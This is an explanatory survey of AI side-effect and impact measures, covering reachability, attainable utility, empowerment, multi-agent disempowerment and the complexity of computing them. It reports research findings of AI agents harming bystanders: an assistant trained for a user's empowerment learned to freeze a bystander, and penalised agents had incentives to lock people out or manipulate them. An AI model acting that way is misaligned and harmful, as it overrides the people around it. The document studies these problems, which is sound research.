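*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test than toy environments and argued that both relative reachability and attainable utility needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid come alive or die according to how many live neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid and earns points for creating cells in marked places or removing unwanted ones. The grid also contains fragile green patterns, which the task reward ignores. The worlds have billions of states, and a small disturbance can spread.

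In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried attainable utility preservation there with a single auxiliary goal. Their program first moved at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each view of the grid into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal from different situations, then trained on the real task with the penalty. The table compares it with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

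| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells, easy version | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

The penalised agent took 8 hours of graphics-processor time per trial, compared with 6 without the penalty, which is very little for a world with billions of states.

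The figures are not very stable. In a separate set of runs on the easy creation task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects rather than 28 per cent, and the results varied with the levels that the program happened to generate. It is also unclear why the method works. Four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one, the opposite of what Turner and colleagues had found in the small worlds, and they could not explain why.

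They also tested a crude penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. In the tasks without randomly appearing cells, this matched or beat their own method on side effects, though it earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with the crude penalty wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. A starting-state baseline works well as long as only the agent changes the world, but the random cells changed it too, as the diner does in the sushi example.

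The side-effect score has its own baseline, which is the green cells that would have been there at the end of a run if the world had evolved without the agent. The score is the distance between those cells and the green cells actually there. Turner and colleagues could calculate it because SafeLife is a program that can be rerun without the agent.

### Counting only what was possible anyway

Krakovna and colleagues argue that side effects matter because someone may want the agent to do something else afterwards. Their future-tasks method therefore adds to the agent's current reward a bonus for its ability to complete a later task, drawn at random from all the states it might have to reach. A goal that takes N steps contributes γ^N.

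On its own, this bonus brings back the sushi problem. Suppose the state "sushi on the belt" turns into "sushi eaten" unless the agent steps in. The agent can reach either state while the sushi is on the belt, but it can't return to the first state once the sushi is eaten. Krakovna and colleagues show that the agent gains by stepping in unless the designer considers "eaten" at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely a future goal as "on the belt". At γ = 0.99, that is 100 times as likely.

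Their solution is an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start. The real agent and the reference agent both set off for the same goal, and the bonus arrives only when both have got there:

γ^max(N, N′)

N′ is the number of steps the reference agent needs to reach a goal. If the diner has eaten the sushi in the reference world, the reference agent can never reach a state with sushi in it, so N′ is infinite and that goal adds nothing to the bonus, whatever the real agent does. The real agent also gains nothing by reaching a goal faster than the reference agent. In a world without chance, doing nothing therefore maximises the bonus, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to interfere. The incentives are then the same as those of relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

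This method runs into the same computing limits. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in versions of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where the agent collects coins and can reach them faster by pushing boxes into places they can't be moved out of. With two boxes, the exact method removed both of the side effects that an unpenalised agent caused. With three, it ran out of memory. When a neural network estimated the bonus instead, about one side effect per run remained, down from three. In the sushi restaurant, the network version interfered in 64% of runs without the reference agent and in 5% with it.

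Chance causes a different difficulty. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, a person walks into the room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should not stop the person from breaking the vase, and should not break it itself when the person would have left it intact. Averaging over both outcomes gives a baseline with a vase that is 10% broken, which matches neither. The reference world should instead have the same chance events as the actual one, including whether the person is clumsy that day. A simulator can do this by reusing its random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do it elsewhere.

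### When B reacts to A

The diner eats the sushi no matter what, but most people respond to what others are doing. The counterfactual then has to include how B would have responded to something A never did.

Suppose B can phone a porter, who will open the corridor door if it is shut. A opens the door, and B stays in cell 1 and reads. To find A's effect, we imagine the door still shut and recount the cells B can reach. If we hold B's behaviour fixed, B goes on reading and can reach three cells, so A's effect is four. If we let B respond, B phones the porter, the door opens and A's effect is zero. We can't tell which answer is right from what actually happened, because B never phoned the porter, so we need a model of B.

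Work on teams of artificial agents has run into both versions. *MAGIC* (2026), a method for training such teams, replaces one agent's action with alternatives, keeps the others' simultaneous actions fixed, and uses a learned model to predict what happens to its teammates afterwards. Its results can only be as accurate as the model's predictions of how the teammates would respond. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating accidents involving several AI agents, removes an agent from a replay and lets the rest adjust. If the others can make up for any one agent's absence, every agent's measured effect is close to zero. For example, if two people have keys to the same door, B still gets through when either one is removed, so neither has any measured effect, even though B would lose four cells if both were removed.

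Replays can also show an effect where there is none. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) considers rerunning an AI agent's work from a chosen step to see whether the outcome changes. The rerun also makes all the later random choices afresh, so an early step that did not matter will seem to matter when the decisive later step comes out differently. The paper proposes looking for the last step at which a fresh decision still makes a measurable difference. In the corridor, if B tosses a coin to decide whether to ring the porter, rerunning the morning without A's lamp gives B a different number of cells half the time, purely because of the coin.

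Suppose A moves a vase from a high shelf to a table, and B, who could not reach the shelf, decides to smash it. Without A's action the vase would be whole, so the inaction baseline makes A responsible for the breakage. Holding B's actions fixed in the comparison doesn't help, because B would have swung at an empty table and the vase would still have survived. An agent under such a penalty has a reason to stop B from making the choice, for instance by locking B out of the room. This tendency is called clinginess. It resembles taking the sushi, but a better baseline does not fix it, because B's choice depends on what A did.

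Penalizing A for B's reactions gives A a reason to restrict B. Exempting whatever B chooses removes that reason, but it lets A cause any amount of damage without penalty by getting B to do it through persuasion, payment or threats. Any rule in between has to separate making a choice possible from manipulating someone into it. That probably requires a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable, and counting states doesn't provide one.

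### Whose options the measures count

A more basic problem is that these measures concern A's options, while the question is about B's. The policies in the formula for R(x; y) are A's own, so relative reachability measures what A can still bring about. Attainable utility measures how well A could achieve various goals. *Be Considerate* (2021) likewise describes the future-tasks bonus as resting on the agent's "own ability" to complete later tasks. Naiff and Goel call such measures indexical.

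The corridor shows how much A's options can differ from B's. Suppose B wanders at random and A shuts the door, which only A can operate. B loses four of its seven cells, so the relative reachability penalty over those seven cells, without discounting and with B as the agent doing the reaching, is 4/7, or 0.57. With A as that agent, the penalty is zero, because A can reopen the door at any time and B will eventually wander through. It stays at zero even if A never reopens the door. If A instead jams the door permanently open, A is penalized for losing every state in which the door is shut, although B is no worse off.

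Naiff and Goel also discuss an alternative that Armstrong and Levinstein proposed in 2017, which ignores abilities and compares billions of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, with their values in the baseline. Such a list could record that the door was shut, but it would not record that B was behind it without a key.

Counting the states that remain accessible to anyone would not be enough either, because other people can keep a state accessible while the bystander's own actions lose their influence. Yang and colleagues preferred empowerment for this reason. Including the bystander's actions in the measure requires an account of how the bystander behaves.

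## An assistant and a bystander: measuring the options of someone the system does not serve

A robot that helps a nurse may obstruct a patient. In a 2025 conference abstract about caregiving, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner pointed out that research on assistants had overlooked the other people present, such as caregivers and family members. They posted a full paper, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, in November 2025 and have since revised it with Claire Jie Zhang as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. In their setting, A is the assistant, a second agent is the user it serves, and B is a bystander.

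Yang and colleagues start from B's effective empowerment, which they calculate at every step of a run and add up, with a discount for later steps. Call the expected total J. The disempowerment that A causes is

D = J(reference A) − J(learned A)

and A disempowers B if D is above zero. The user and B follow the same policies in both terms, so any difference comes from A.

Yang and colleagues prefer this to reachability because B can lose control without losing access. In the corridor, suppose B is in cell 1 and A stands in cell 2 half the time. B can still reach both cells. But if B chooses evenly between stepping right and staying, the choice carries 0.31 bits of information about where B ends up, compared with 1 bit when the way is clear. They argue that reachability measures would not change in such cases. A plain count of reachable cells would not, but the discounted reachability of cell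 2 would fall from 0.9 to 0.82 (at γ = 0.9), because B now needs two attempts on average. Their argument is stronger when A moves B. If A pushes B's wheelchair around the building on a timetable, B may get to every room without any control over where they go or when.

### When small trade-offs add up

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about local trade-offs, which are actions that raise the user's empowerment over the rest of the run and lower B's, compared with what the reference assistant would do from the same state. If A makes these trade-offs more often than the reference assistant, and B loses more empowerment through them than it gains from everything else A does, then A disempowers B. For example, if A makes three extra trade-offs that each lower B's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits, B ends up worse off as long as it gains less than 0.6 bits elsewhere.

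The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about gains elsewhere. Checking that assumption would require calculating B's empowerment under both assistants in all the other situations, and anyone who could do that could calculate the disempowerment directly.

The theorem also seems to count some losses more than once. Suppose A stands in B's doorway for five steps, when the reference would have moved off at once, and B loses 1 bit per step as a result. The loss at each step includes everything B will lose from then on, so, ignoring the discount, the five losses are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 bits. Three of them are at least 3 bits, which gives a total of at least 9, but B lost only 5. If an earlier action by A had gained B 7 bits, B would be better off overall, but the theorem would still predict a loss. The experiments don't rely on the theorem, so this doesn't affect their results.

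### Boxes in a hallway

The experiments use a set of grid worlds called Disempower-Grid, where walls and movable boxes block the way. The user and B each head for a goal square, earn a point for reaching it, and then get a new goal elsewhere. A can't see the goals. In some versions A has a body and can move only the boxes next to it. In others it has no body and can move any box, but can't stand in anyone's way.

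For the main experiment, Yang and colleagues generated 100 five-by-five grid layouts in each of four conditions. They estimated empowerment three steps ahead from sampled rollouts. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the assistant's objective and capabilities. (The caption of the results table has "user" where the main text refers to the bystander.) The rates differed greatly between objectives on the same layouts, and a more capable assistant did not always do more harm.

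The earlier version of the paper used hand-designed layouts with a narrow hallway, and described such a bottleneck as necessary for disempowerment. In one layout, A helps the user by pushing a box to the right, which shuts B in the hallway. A could have helped just as much by stepping aside, but it does not know where anyone is going and has no reason to pull the box back. When A could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less and reduced B's options about as much as before.

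The high rates are convincing, but the low ones are hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues do not state how far B's empowerment had to fall for a layout to count. If any fall counted, sampling noise alone would cause about half of the unaffected layouts to be counted as disempowering. Noise can't explain a rate of 96%, but if any fall counted, a rate of 27% would mean that B's empowerment usually stayed the same or rose. The layouts also begin with the user boxed in and the boxes off B's path, so the user has a lot to gain and B has a lot to lose.

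### Why an assistant would freeze a bystander

In another hand-designed layout, A had no body but could freeze B in place for four steps. A was rewarded only for the user's empowerment, and it froze B more often as training went on. As the freezing increased, the user's empowerment rose and B's fell.

This is probably because B is also an obstacle. Only one person at a time fits through the hallway, so B's wandering makes the results of the user's moves less certain. If B is in the next square half the time, the user's choice between stepping there and staying carries 0.31 bits, just as B's did when A stood in cell 2. Once A has frozen B somewhere else, the user's choice carries 1 bit. Right after the freeze begins, B's own score is zero, because the freeze lasts four steps and the measure covers only the next three, so nothing B does can affect where it will be at the end of them.

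### Rewarding the assistant for both people

An obvious remedy is to reward A for the sum of the user's empowerment and B's, one of several ways to combine empowerment across people. Yang and colleagues tested it on 110 variations of a single layout, which differed only in where they placed a key and the stationary goals. A had a body in all of them. An assistant trained on the user's empowerment alone disempowered B in 106 variations. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and A couldn't push the box there.

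That is a rate of 96%, but it is not comparable with the rates from the main experiment because all 110 variations share the same walls, boxes and starting positions. This makes them closer to repeated tests of one floor plan than to tests of 110 different ones.

With the joint reward, B's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 variations and did not change significantly in the rest. (An appendix lists 51 with a rise and 55 without, which would make it 48%.) B's empowerment was 2.08% higher than with a random assistant in the variations where it rose, and 0.59% lower in the others. B also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less than with an assistant that served only the user. The earlier conference abstract gave a more hopeful account, describing extensions that empower one person without harming another.

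### Two models of the same bystander

The definition of disempowerment uses the policy that B actually follows, so a bystander who always takes the one shortest path to a known goal, like the B who always stepped right in the corridor, has no effective empowerment to lose. More generally, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* shows that, for a single action, effective empowerment can't exceed the entropy of the person's next move.

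The program that estimates empowerment avoids this by using a different model of B. It varies B's first action, has everyone else move at random, and records only the square where B ends up. B's trained policy therefore determines which situations come up during a run, but the program uses random moves to estimate how much control B has in each one.

Because A also moves at random in these rollouts, the estimate reflects what A has already done, such as leaving a box in the hallway, but not what A would do next. Suppose A stood beside an open door, ready to shut it if B came near. As long as B stayed away, the estimate would show little or no loss of options for B.

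Varying only the first action also makes the numbers smaller. Suppose B stands in cell 3 of the corridor, right in front of the door, and makes three random moves. Opening the door adds 0.92 bits to the information the three moves together give about B's final cell, but only 0.25 bits to the information the first move gives.

### The same measure in a home or an office

The reference assistant in Disempower-Grid picks its actions uniformly at random, which is a problem when A can freeze B. If one in ten of its possible actions were a freeze, a random A would keep B frozen about a third of the time, and a trained A that froze B a quarter of the time could look like an improvement. An idle reference would be stricter, though it has the drawbacks of other inaction baselines. The random reference would not work at all in a home or an office. A robot moving at random around a kitchen, or a program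 taking random actions in a shared calendar, would do so much damage that almost any real assistant would look good for bystanders by comparison.

B also never adapts to A. Yang and colleagues chose this deliberately, to show that disempowerment can arise even in the simplest case. The assumption is reasonable for strangers who pass a robot once in a hospital corridor, but much less so for a family that lives with one. The family would soon learn to move the box back, and the real loss would then be smaller than the measured one. Or they might stop using the hallway, and the loss could disappear from the estimate, because the estimate for someone who stays more than three squares away is the same whether or not the hallway is blocked.

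B may also need time to adapt to a change that leaves its empowerment the same. Suppose an assistant rewires a house so that each light switch works a different lamp from before. B's actions carry as much information as they did, so B's empowerment is unchanged, but B gets the wrong lamp every time until it learns the new arrangement. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a similar result about the information that a person's behaviour reveals about their goal. Reshuffling which outcome each goal leads to preserves all of that information but can reduce the person's chance of achieving any goal to zero.

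Other researchers have tried to let people respond. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) treat each agent's actions as noise for the others, and adjust all the agents until none could raise its own empowerment by changing alone. When two agents were mechanically linked, the stronger one came to dominate, but they cooperated if they were about equally strong. A fixed B can't show this dependence on relative strength. But each agent still chooses its actual next move on the assumption that the others will do nothing.

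*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) instead gives the robot an explicit model of how people behave for each goal they might have. The people in the model can adapt to what the robot has done so far, but not to its policy, which they can't observe. Because the measure is based on how likely people are to achieve each goal, the rewired lamps would count as a loss for B if B hadn't yet learned the new arrangement. The risk is that the model of people is convenient but inaccurate, which Heitzig and Potham call "wishful thinking". For instance, a robot that assumes B will easily find a way round will conclude that blocking B barely reduces B's chances of achieving B's goals.

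Another difficulty, mainly in offices, is that nobody has a list of what a colleague can do. B has a handful of moves in the grid, but elsewhere the modeller has to write the list, and the estimate depends on it. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives an example with 100 actions, of which 99 have the same effect. If all 100 are equally likely, the result is about 0.08 bits, whereas the maximum over all ways of assigning probabilities to the actions is 1 bit. Suppose the 99 are ways of staying at a desk and the last is leaving the room. Locking the door then reduces the estimate of B's options by about 0.08 bits. If the list has only two entries, "stay" and "leave", locking the door reduces it by 1 bit. The maximum would be the same for both lists, but the estimates in Disempower-Grid treat B's actions as equally likely.

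Looking three steps ahead suits a small grid. If B can move one square at a time in four directions, it can get from the centre of an empty five-by-five grid to 21 of the 25 squares within three steps. In a building, three steps might not take B out of the room. Adding up the estimates over a whole run helps with a blocked hallway, because the blockage affects the estimates once B gets close to it. It would not help much with another of Yang and colleagues' examples, an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, because the manager's coworkers might not need those rooms until the following week.

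Looking further ahead takes much more computation, even in the grid. If the user, B and A had five actions each, the number of sequences would rise from about 2 million over three steps to almost 4 trillion over six.

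## Box-pushing puzzles and the Game of Life: what is proved about computing reachability

A program that looks six steps ahead in the hallway can avoid trying all 4 trillion sequences of actions by remembering which states it has visited, because many sequences lead to the same state. How much this helps depends on how the modeller describes the world. If the modeller lists every state, working out what B can reach is easy. If the modeller gives a short set of rules instead, the calculation may take too long to be practical. If those rules let the world grow without limit, there may be no program that gets the answer right in every case.

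### A list of states

Given a list, a program starts from B's current state and marks every state one move away. It repeats this from each newly marked state until it finds no new ones. It never examines a state twice, so the work grows in proportion to the number of states and moves. The corridor with the open door has seven cells and three moves, so the search takes 21 checks. With the twenty light switches, B has 23 moves and the search takes about 169 million checks, which an ordinary computer can do in a few seconds.

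Instead of writing out seven million states by hand, a modeller would write a short description, such as "there are twenty switches and B can flip any of them", and let a program generate the list of states. Adding a twenty-first switch barely lengthens the description but doubles the list, so a search that is fast relative to the length of the list can be extremely slow relative to the length of the description.

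### A set of rules

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, analysed descriptions of this compact kind, made up of true-or-false conditions and actions that have preconditions and change some of the conditions. He proved that deciding whether any sequence of actions leads to a given goal is PSPACE-complete.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem's description, with no limit on time. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Computer scientists generally assume no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

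Reachability is hard to compute partly because the shortest plan can be far longer than the description of the system. Suppose an electrician wires the twenty switches in a row so that B can always flip switch 1, but can flip any other switch only when the one just before it is on and all the ones before that are off. Starting with every switch off, B needs 1,048,575 flips to reach the state where only switch 20 is on. At one flip per second, that takes about twelve days, and the same task with forty switches would take about 35,000 years.

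A program can check whether such a plan exists without storing the plan. To find out whether B can get from one state to another in a million steps, it tries every state as the halfway point and checks whether B can complete each half in half a million steps. It splits each half the same way until only single steps are left. With twenty on/off conditions, this takes about twenty levels of halving, so the program needs to hold only about twenty states in memory at once. However, it may have to make around 10¹²⁶ checks, most of them repeats. Keeping a list of the million possible states would be much faster here, but neither method would be practical with a hundred conditions.

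The original switches don't cause this problem, because B can flip each of them at any time. Bylander proved that planning is easy when actions have no preconditions. He also proved that it is PSPACE-complete even when each action changes only one condition, if the action may depend on several others, as in the wired row. The wired row itself is easy to solve because its solution follows a simple pattern. The theorem concerns the difficulty of solving every puzzle such wiring could produce with a single method.

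Box-pushing puzzles are just as hard. In Sokoban, the player must get every box in a warehouse into a storage location by pushing one box at a time, never pulling. Culberson (1997), in *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete*, showed how to build a warehouse that imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The positions of the boxes record the symbols, and the player can avoid getting a box stuck only by carrying out the machine's next step. The puzzle has a solution exactly when the machine stops and accepts its input. A fast method for deciding which Sokoban puzzles have solutions would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE.

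In Sokoban, the player has to get the boxes into a particular arrangement, whereas in the corridor we asked which cells B could reach. The puzzle Push-1 involves the corridor's version of the question, because a robot that pushes one block at a time only has to reach a given square. Researchers had known since 2000 that Push-1 was at least as hard as NP-complete problems, but not exactly how hard. Brunner, Chung and colleagues (2025) proved in *Pushing Blocks without Fixed Walls via Checkable Gizmos* that it is PSPACE-complete too, even when the grid has no fixed walls.

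Being able to undo moves is good for B, but it can make B's options harder to calculate. Puzzles can be PSPACE-complete even when boxes never get permanently stuck. *Push-Pull Block Puzzles are Hard* (2017) proves this for some puzzles in which the robot can pull as well as push, and so can undo any sequence of moves. Bylander's results also show that the problem can be easier when actions can't be undone. If actions can make conditions true but never false, B never needs to repeat an action, so plans stay short and the problem drops to NP-complete.

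### A world that can run any program

A program with enough time can find the answer to any finite puzzle, but this no longer holds in worlds of unlimited size. Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, describe Conway's Game of Life as able to simulate any two-dimensional cellular automaton, which is a grid whose cells all update by the same local rule. The Game of Life can also run any computer program if its starting cells are laid out in the right pattern.

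Because Life can imitate any Turing machine, some questions about it are undecidable, meaning no program can answer them correctly in every case. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. *Emergence Explained* applies this result to whether a Life pattern ever settles into a stable or repeating configuration. A program that could always answer that question could also tell whether any Turing machine stops, so no such program can exist.

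Life has no agents, but we can add one, B, who may switch on one cell at the start. Whether B can ever bring about a particular pattern is undecidable in general. If we run the game and the pattern appears, we know B can bring it about. If it hasn't appeared after a billion steps, it might still appear later, and there is no general rule for when to stop. Culberson notes that an infinite version of Sokoban is uncomputable for the same reason.

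On a finite board the configurations must eventually repeat, so a program can run the game until they do. *Game of Life on Graphs* (2021) points out that this may take an exponential number of steps. SafeLife's boards are finite, so undecidability doesn't affect them.

Salo and Törmä's own result concerns a modeller who knows only part of the world, like someone who has a complete plan of an office but knows nothing about the rest of the building. They fix the cells in one finite region and let the cells outside it take any values. Deciding whether the region could ever change from one given pattern to another is then at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

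### The room behind the puzzle

All of these results concern what one agent can reach, or involve no agent at all. An illustrative example extends them to A's effect on B. B stands at the entrance to a Sokoban puzzle, and solving the puzzle opens a room with a light switch. Before B begins, A can brick up the room.

B can bring about the same arrangements of boxes whether or not A places the bricks, so these arrangements cancel out when we subtract one count from the other, leaving only the states with B in the room. If the puzzle has a solution, the bricks stop B from reaching those states. If it has none, B could never have entered the room, and A's effect is zero. A method that could always determine whether A's effect is zero could therefore determine whether any Sokoban puzzle has a solution.

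The problem stays hard even if an approximate answer is enough. A method accurate to within a factor of a thousand would still distinguish zero from one, because a thousand times zero is zero. Allowing a fixed error in bits doesn't help either. Suppose the puzzle has at most 2¹⁰⁰ states and the room has 200 switches that work freely. With a long enough horizon, B's empowerment is at most 100 bits without the room and at least 200 with it. An estimate of A's effect that could be off by 49 bits would still show whether the puzzle has a solution.

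If a computer with unlimited memory replaces the puzzle, and the door opens when its program stops, then A's effect on B is zero exactly when the program runs forever. Whether A has any effect on B is therefore undecidable. Choosing a different signal for the door wouldn't avoid this problem. *More Really is Different* (2008) cites Rice's theorem, by which every non-trivial question about the relationship between a program's inputs and outputs is undecidable.

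The closest published work is on Stackelberg planning, in which a "leader" acts first and tries to make it as costly as possible for a "follower" to reach a goal. Researchers have used it to model attacks on computer networks. *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (Behnke and Steinmetz, 2024) studies whether the leader has a plan that puts the goal out of the follower's reach. In the corridor, A is the leader and B is the follower.

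| Restriction on the world | Can B reach its goal? | Can A stop B? |
|---|---|---|
| None | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Plans of limited length | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Each action needs only true conditions and changes one | Easy (polynomial time) | NP-complete |

In the first row, A's problem is in the same complexity class as B's, even though it contains B's problem, because a program with enough memory to work out B's prospects from one state can reuse that memory for every state A might leave behind. The difference appears when plans are short. B's plan is enough to prove that B can reach its goal, but proving that A can stop B requires more than A's plan, because all of B's possible replies must also be shown to fail. Problems of this form, "is there a move such that every reply fails?", make up the class Σ₂ᴾ, which is probably harder than NP. The last row matters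 most for impact measures, because it shows that even in a world where B's own options are easy to work out, it can be hard to find out whether A can take them away.

### Discounting the far future

One reply is that what B could do a million steps from now hardly matters. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weights of all future steps add up to 100, and those after step 917 add up to less than 0.01, so a calculation can stop there with almost no loss of accuracy.

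This removes the undecidability if a small error is acceptable. B can take only finitely many paths in 917 steps, so a program can follow each of them to its end. But if B has five actions to choose from at each step, there are about 10⁶⁴¹ sequences to follow.

Dynamic programming avoids most of that work. It works backwards from the last step, calculating the best result from each state once and reusing it for every sequence that passes through that state. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, describe the running time of value iteration, a standard method of this kind, as growing linearly with both the horizon and the number of states. For the corridor with twenty switches, 917 steps and one target state, that makes about 155 billion small calculations, which a computer can do in minutes. With a hundred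 switches there would be about 9 × 10³⁰ states, too many for the method to handle.

Kearns and colleagues found a way to avoid any dependence on the number of states. Their program builds a tree of possible futures from the current state. At each point it tries every action, but instead of considering every outcome that chance could produce, it asks a simulator for a small sample of them. With k actions, C samples of each and a horizon of H steps, the work is proportional to

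(kC)ᴴ

which doesn't contain the number of states at all. The method therefore works even in a world with infinitely many states. At a discount factor of 0.5, five steps leave out a total weight of only 0.06, and a tree with five actions and ten samples of each has about 310 million end points. That is a lot, but it is feasible. (The formal guarantee of accuracy requires more steps and many more samples.) At 0.99, the same tree would have about 10¹⁵⁵⁸ end points. Kearns and colleagues show that exponential growth with the horizon is unavoidable without further assumptions.

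Sparse sampling saves work when an action has many possible outcomes, but each push in Sokoban has only one. The hard part is choosing the pushes, and the program would still have to try every sequence of them.

The cut-off works for an average over all states, because each distant state contributes very little, but not for a sum, because the number of distant states can grow faster than their weight shrinks. For example, if B can flip any of a hundred ordinary switches, the discounted reachabilities of all their settings add up to 1.99¹⁰⁰, which is more than 60 per cent of the undiscounted count.

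Discounting can also hide real losses. If the electrician's wiring connects ten switches instead of twenty, B can turn on the last one alone in 1,023 flips, or about 17 minutes at one flip per second. With a discount factor of 0.99 per flip, that state has a reachability of about 0.00003. If A bricked up a room that B could enter only after completing the sequence, the measure would barely change, though most people would mind losing a room they could reach in 17 minutes.

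### A finite universe

Another reply is that undecidability requires unlimited space, and the universe we can affect may be finite. In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd used the laws of physics to calculate how much information the universe can register and how many elementary operations it can have performed since it began. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* gives his estimates as 10⁹⁰ bits and at most 10¹²⁰ operations.

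If this is right, every question about what B can reach can be answered by a finite calculation. But that calculation may need more operations or memory than the universe can provide. A Life board of 20 by 20 cells has 2⁴⁰⁰ configurations, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. A computer could not have finished listing them by now, even if it had used every operation the universe could have performed since it began. Lloyd also interprets his figures as the minimum a quantum computer would need to simulate the whole universe accurately. A machine that calculated A's effect by simulating everything would therefore have to store as much information as the universe does.

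When there are this many states, we can't list them all, but we can sometimes still count them. The corridor with 396 switches also has more than 10¹²⁰ states, and we can count them quickly because each switch doubles the total. Counting is hard because of how conditions depend on one another, and even a finite universe has plenty of room for such dependencies.

### How often the hard cases come up

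The most persuasive reply is that these theorems are about worst cases. A method can fail on a carefully built warehouse and still work well in a normal kitchen. Rolling Stone, an early Sokoban program from the University of Alberta, solved 59 of the 90 puzzles in the original collection. Its general-purpose search algorithm solved none of them without added knowledge of how Sokoban works. Later programs have solved more. Salo and Törmä used SAT solvers, which search for a way to satisfy a long list of yes-or-no constraints, and write that these "constantly impressed and even humbled us". The solvers often found earlier configurations of Life patterns where more specialised programs had failed, even though the general SAT problem is NP-complete.

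Finding a solution proves that B has an option, but B may have the option even if a planner doesn't find a solution. Sometimes we can quickly prove that B lacks it, as when a box is stuck in a corner that isn't a storage location. Otherwise, if the planner stops after an hour without a solution, we still can't be sure whether A's effect is zero.

Estimating the size of the effect also requires counting reachable states. Salge and colleagues did this by adapting a tree search from game-playing programs. The search samples more often from first moves that have already led to many different states, and a variant gives extra weight to states that no other first move has found, such as those beyond a doorway. In their Minecraft-like test world, this did better with fewer samples than picking sequences at random. But such a search can miss states, so its count may be too low. If it finds 60 states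 with the door shut and 80 with the door open, the true numbers might both be 100.

Approximate counters that use SAT solvers can guarantee both upper and lower bounds on the number of states. They add random conditions, each of which rules out about half of the states, until few enough are left to list. If 40 states remain after ten conditions, the estimate is 40 × 2¹⁰, or 40,960. This works well for a single total, as long as the solver can handle the constraints. But A's effect is the difference between two totals, and in the corridor with twenty switches and a horizon of six, they differ by less than 2 per cent. If each estimate could be wrong by 1 per cent, the combined error could exceed that difference.

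Hard cases also occur outside mathematics because people create them on purpose. Suppose A changes the password on B's computer to a long random string. Some sequence of keystrokes still unlocks it, so B has lost nothing if every possible sequence counts as an option. In practice, B would never find the password. The blocked room raises the same problem, because it would count as B's option even if B needed a thousand years to solve the puzzle.

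Bylander remarks that "no intelligent creature has the time to perform intractable computations". That is a good reason to count only the options B could find with a realistic amount of thought. A program could estimate those options by imitating B's search, which can't take much longer than the search itself. But calculating A's effect would then require an accurate model of how B thinks, and two people in front of the same puzzle would have different options.

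### What B can't see

So far, B has always known which state it was in. If the corridor is dark and B's steps sometimes fail, B can only assign a probability to each cell it might be in. Even with seven cells, there are infinitely many ways to assign these probabilities, so having few states no longer makes the calculation easy.

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003 that planning under these conditions can be undecidable, even when there are finitely many states and all of them are listed explicitly. If plans can be any length, no program can always tell whether B has one that reaches its goal with more than a given probability. Setting a maximum length makes the question decidable, because B then has only finitely many plans.

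Adding a second person makes planning very hard to compute, even over a fixed horizon. Suppose B and the porter want to meet somewhere in the building, and each can see only part of it. Each needs a plan for everything they might observe, and B's best plan depends on how the porter plans to respond to observations that B never sees. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that planning for two such partners is complete for the complexity class NEXP, even with a fixed horizon and a full list of states. NEXP-complete problems are proved to have no polynomial-time solution, which is still unproved for PSPACE-complete problems.

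### A calculator inside the world

Every calculation above assumes that the calculator is outside the world it models. When A works out its own effect on B, A is part of that world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that an agent inside its environment is smaller than the environment, so it can't hold an accurate, detailed model of it. They also describe a problem with counterfactuals. Suppose A knows itself well enough to be certain that it will open the door. To find its effect, it has to calculate what B could do if the door stayed shut. But A gives that a probability of zero, so the usual formula for conditional probability divides zero by zero.

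Logical proof doesn't solve this. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent that wants as much money as possible and can take either five dollars or ten. It searches for proofs of what it would get in each case, and takes the five if it proves that this pays more. Given enough time to search, it always takes the five. The agent can prove that taking the ten would leave it with nothing, because any statement of the form "if I take the ten, then ..." is true when it doesn't take the ten. If A reasoned this way, it could "prove" that B would have been no better off with the door open, because A was going to leave it shut.

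The calculator's answer can also change the result. In another made-up example, the room that A may brick up has an electronic lock that opens only if the calculator prints "no effect". If the calculator prints that, B could have entered the room, so the bricks do have an effect. If it prints anything else, the lock stays shut and the bricks change nothing. The calculator is wrong either way, however powerful it is and however small the building. *Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics* (2017) traces the undecidability of Life to a similar reversal and compares it with the liar paradox, "I am lying".

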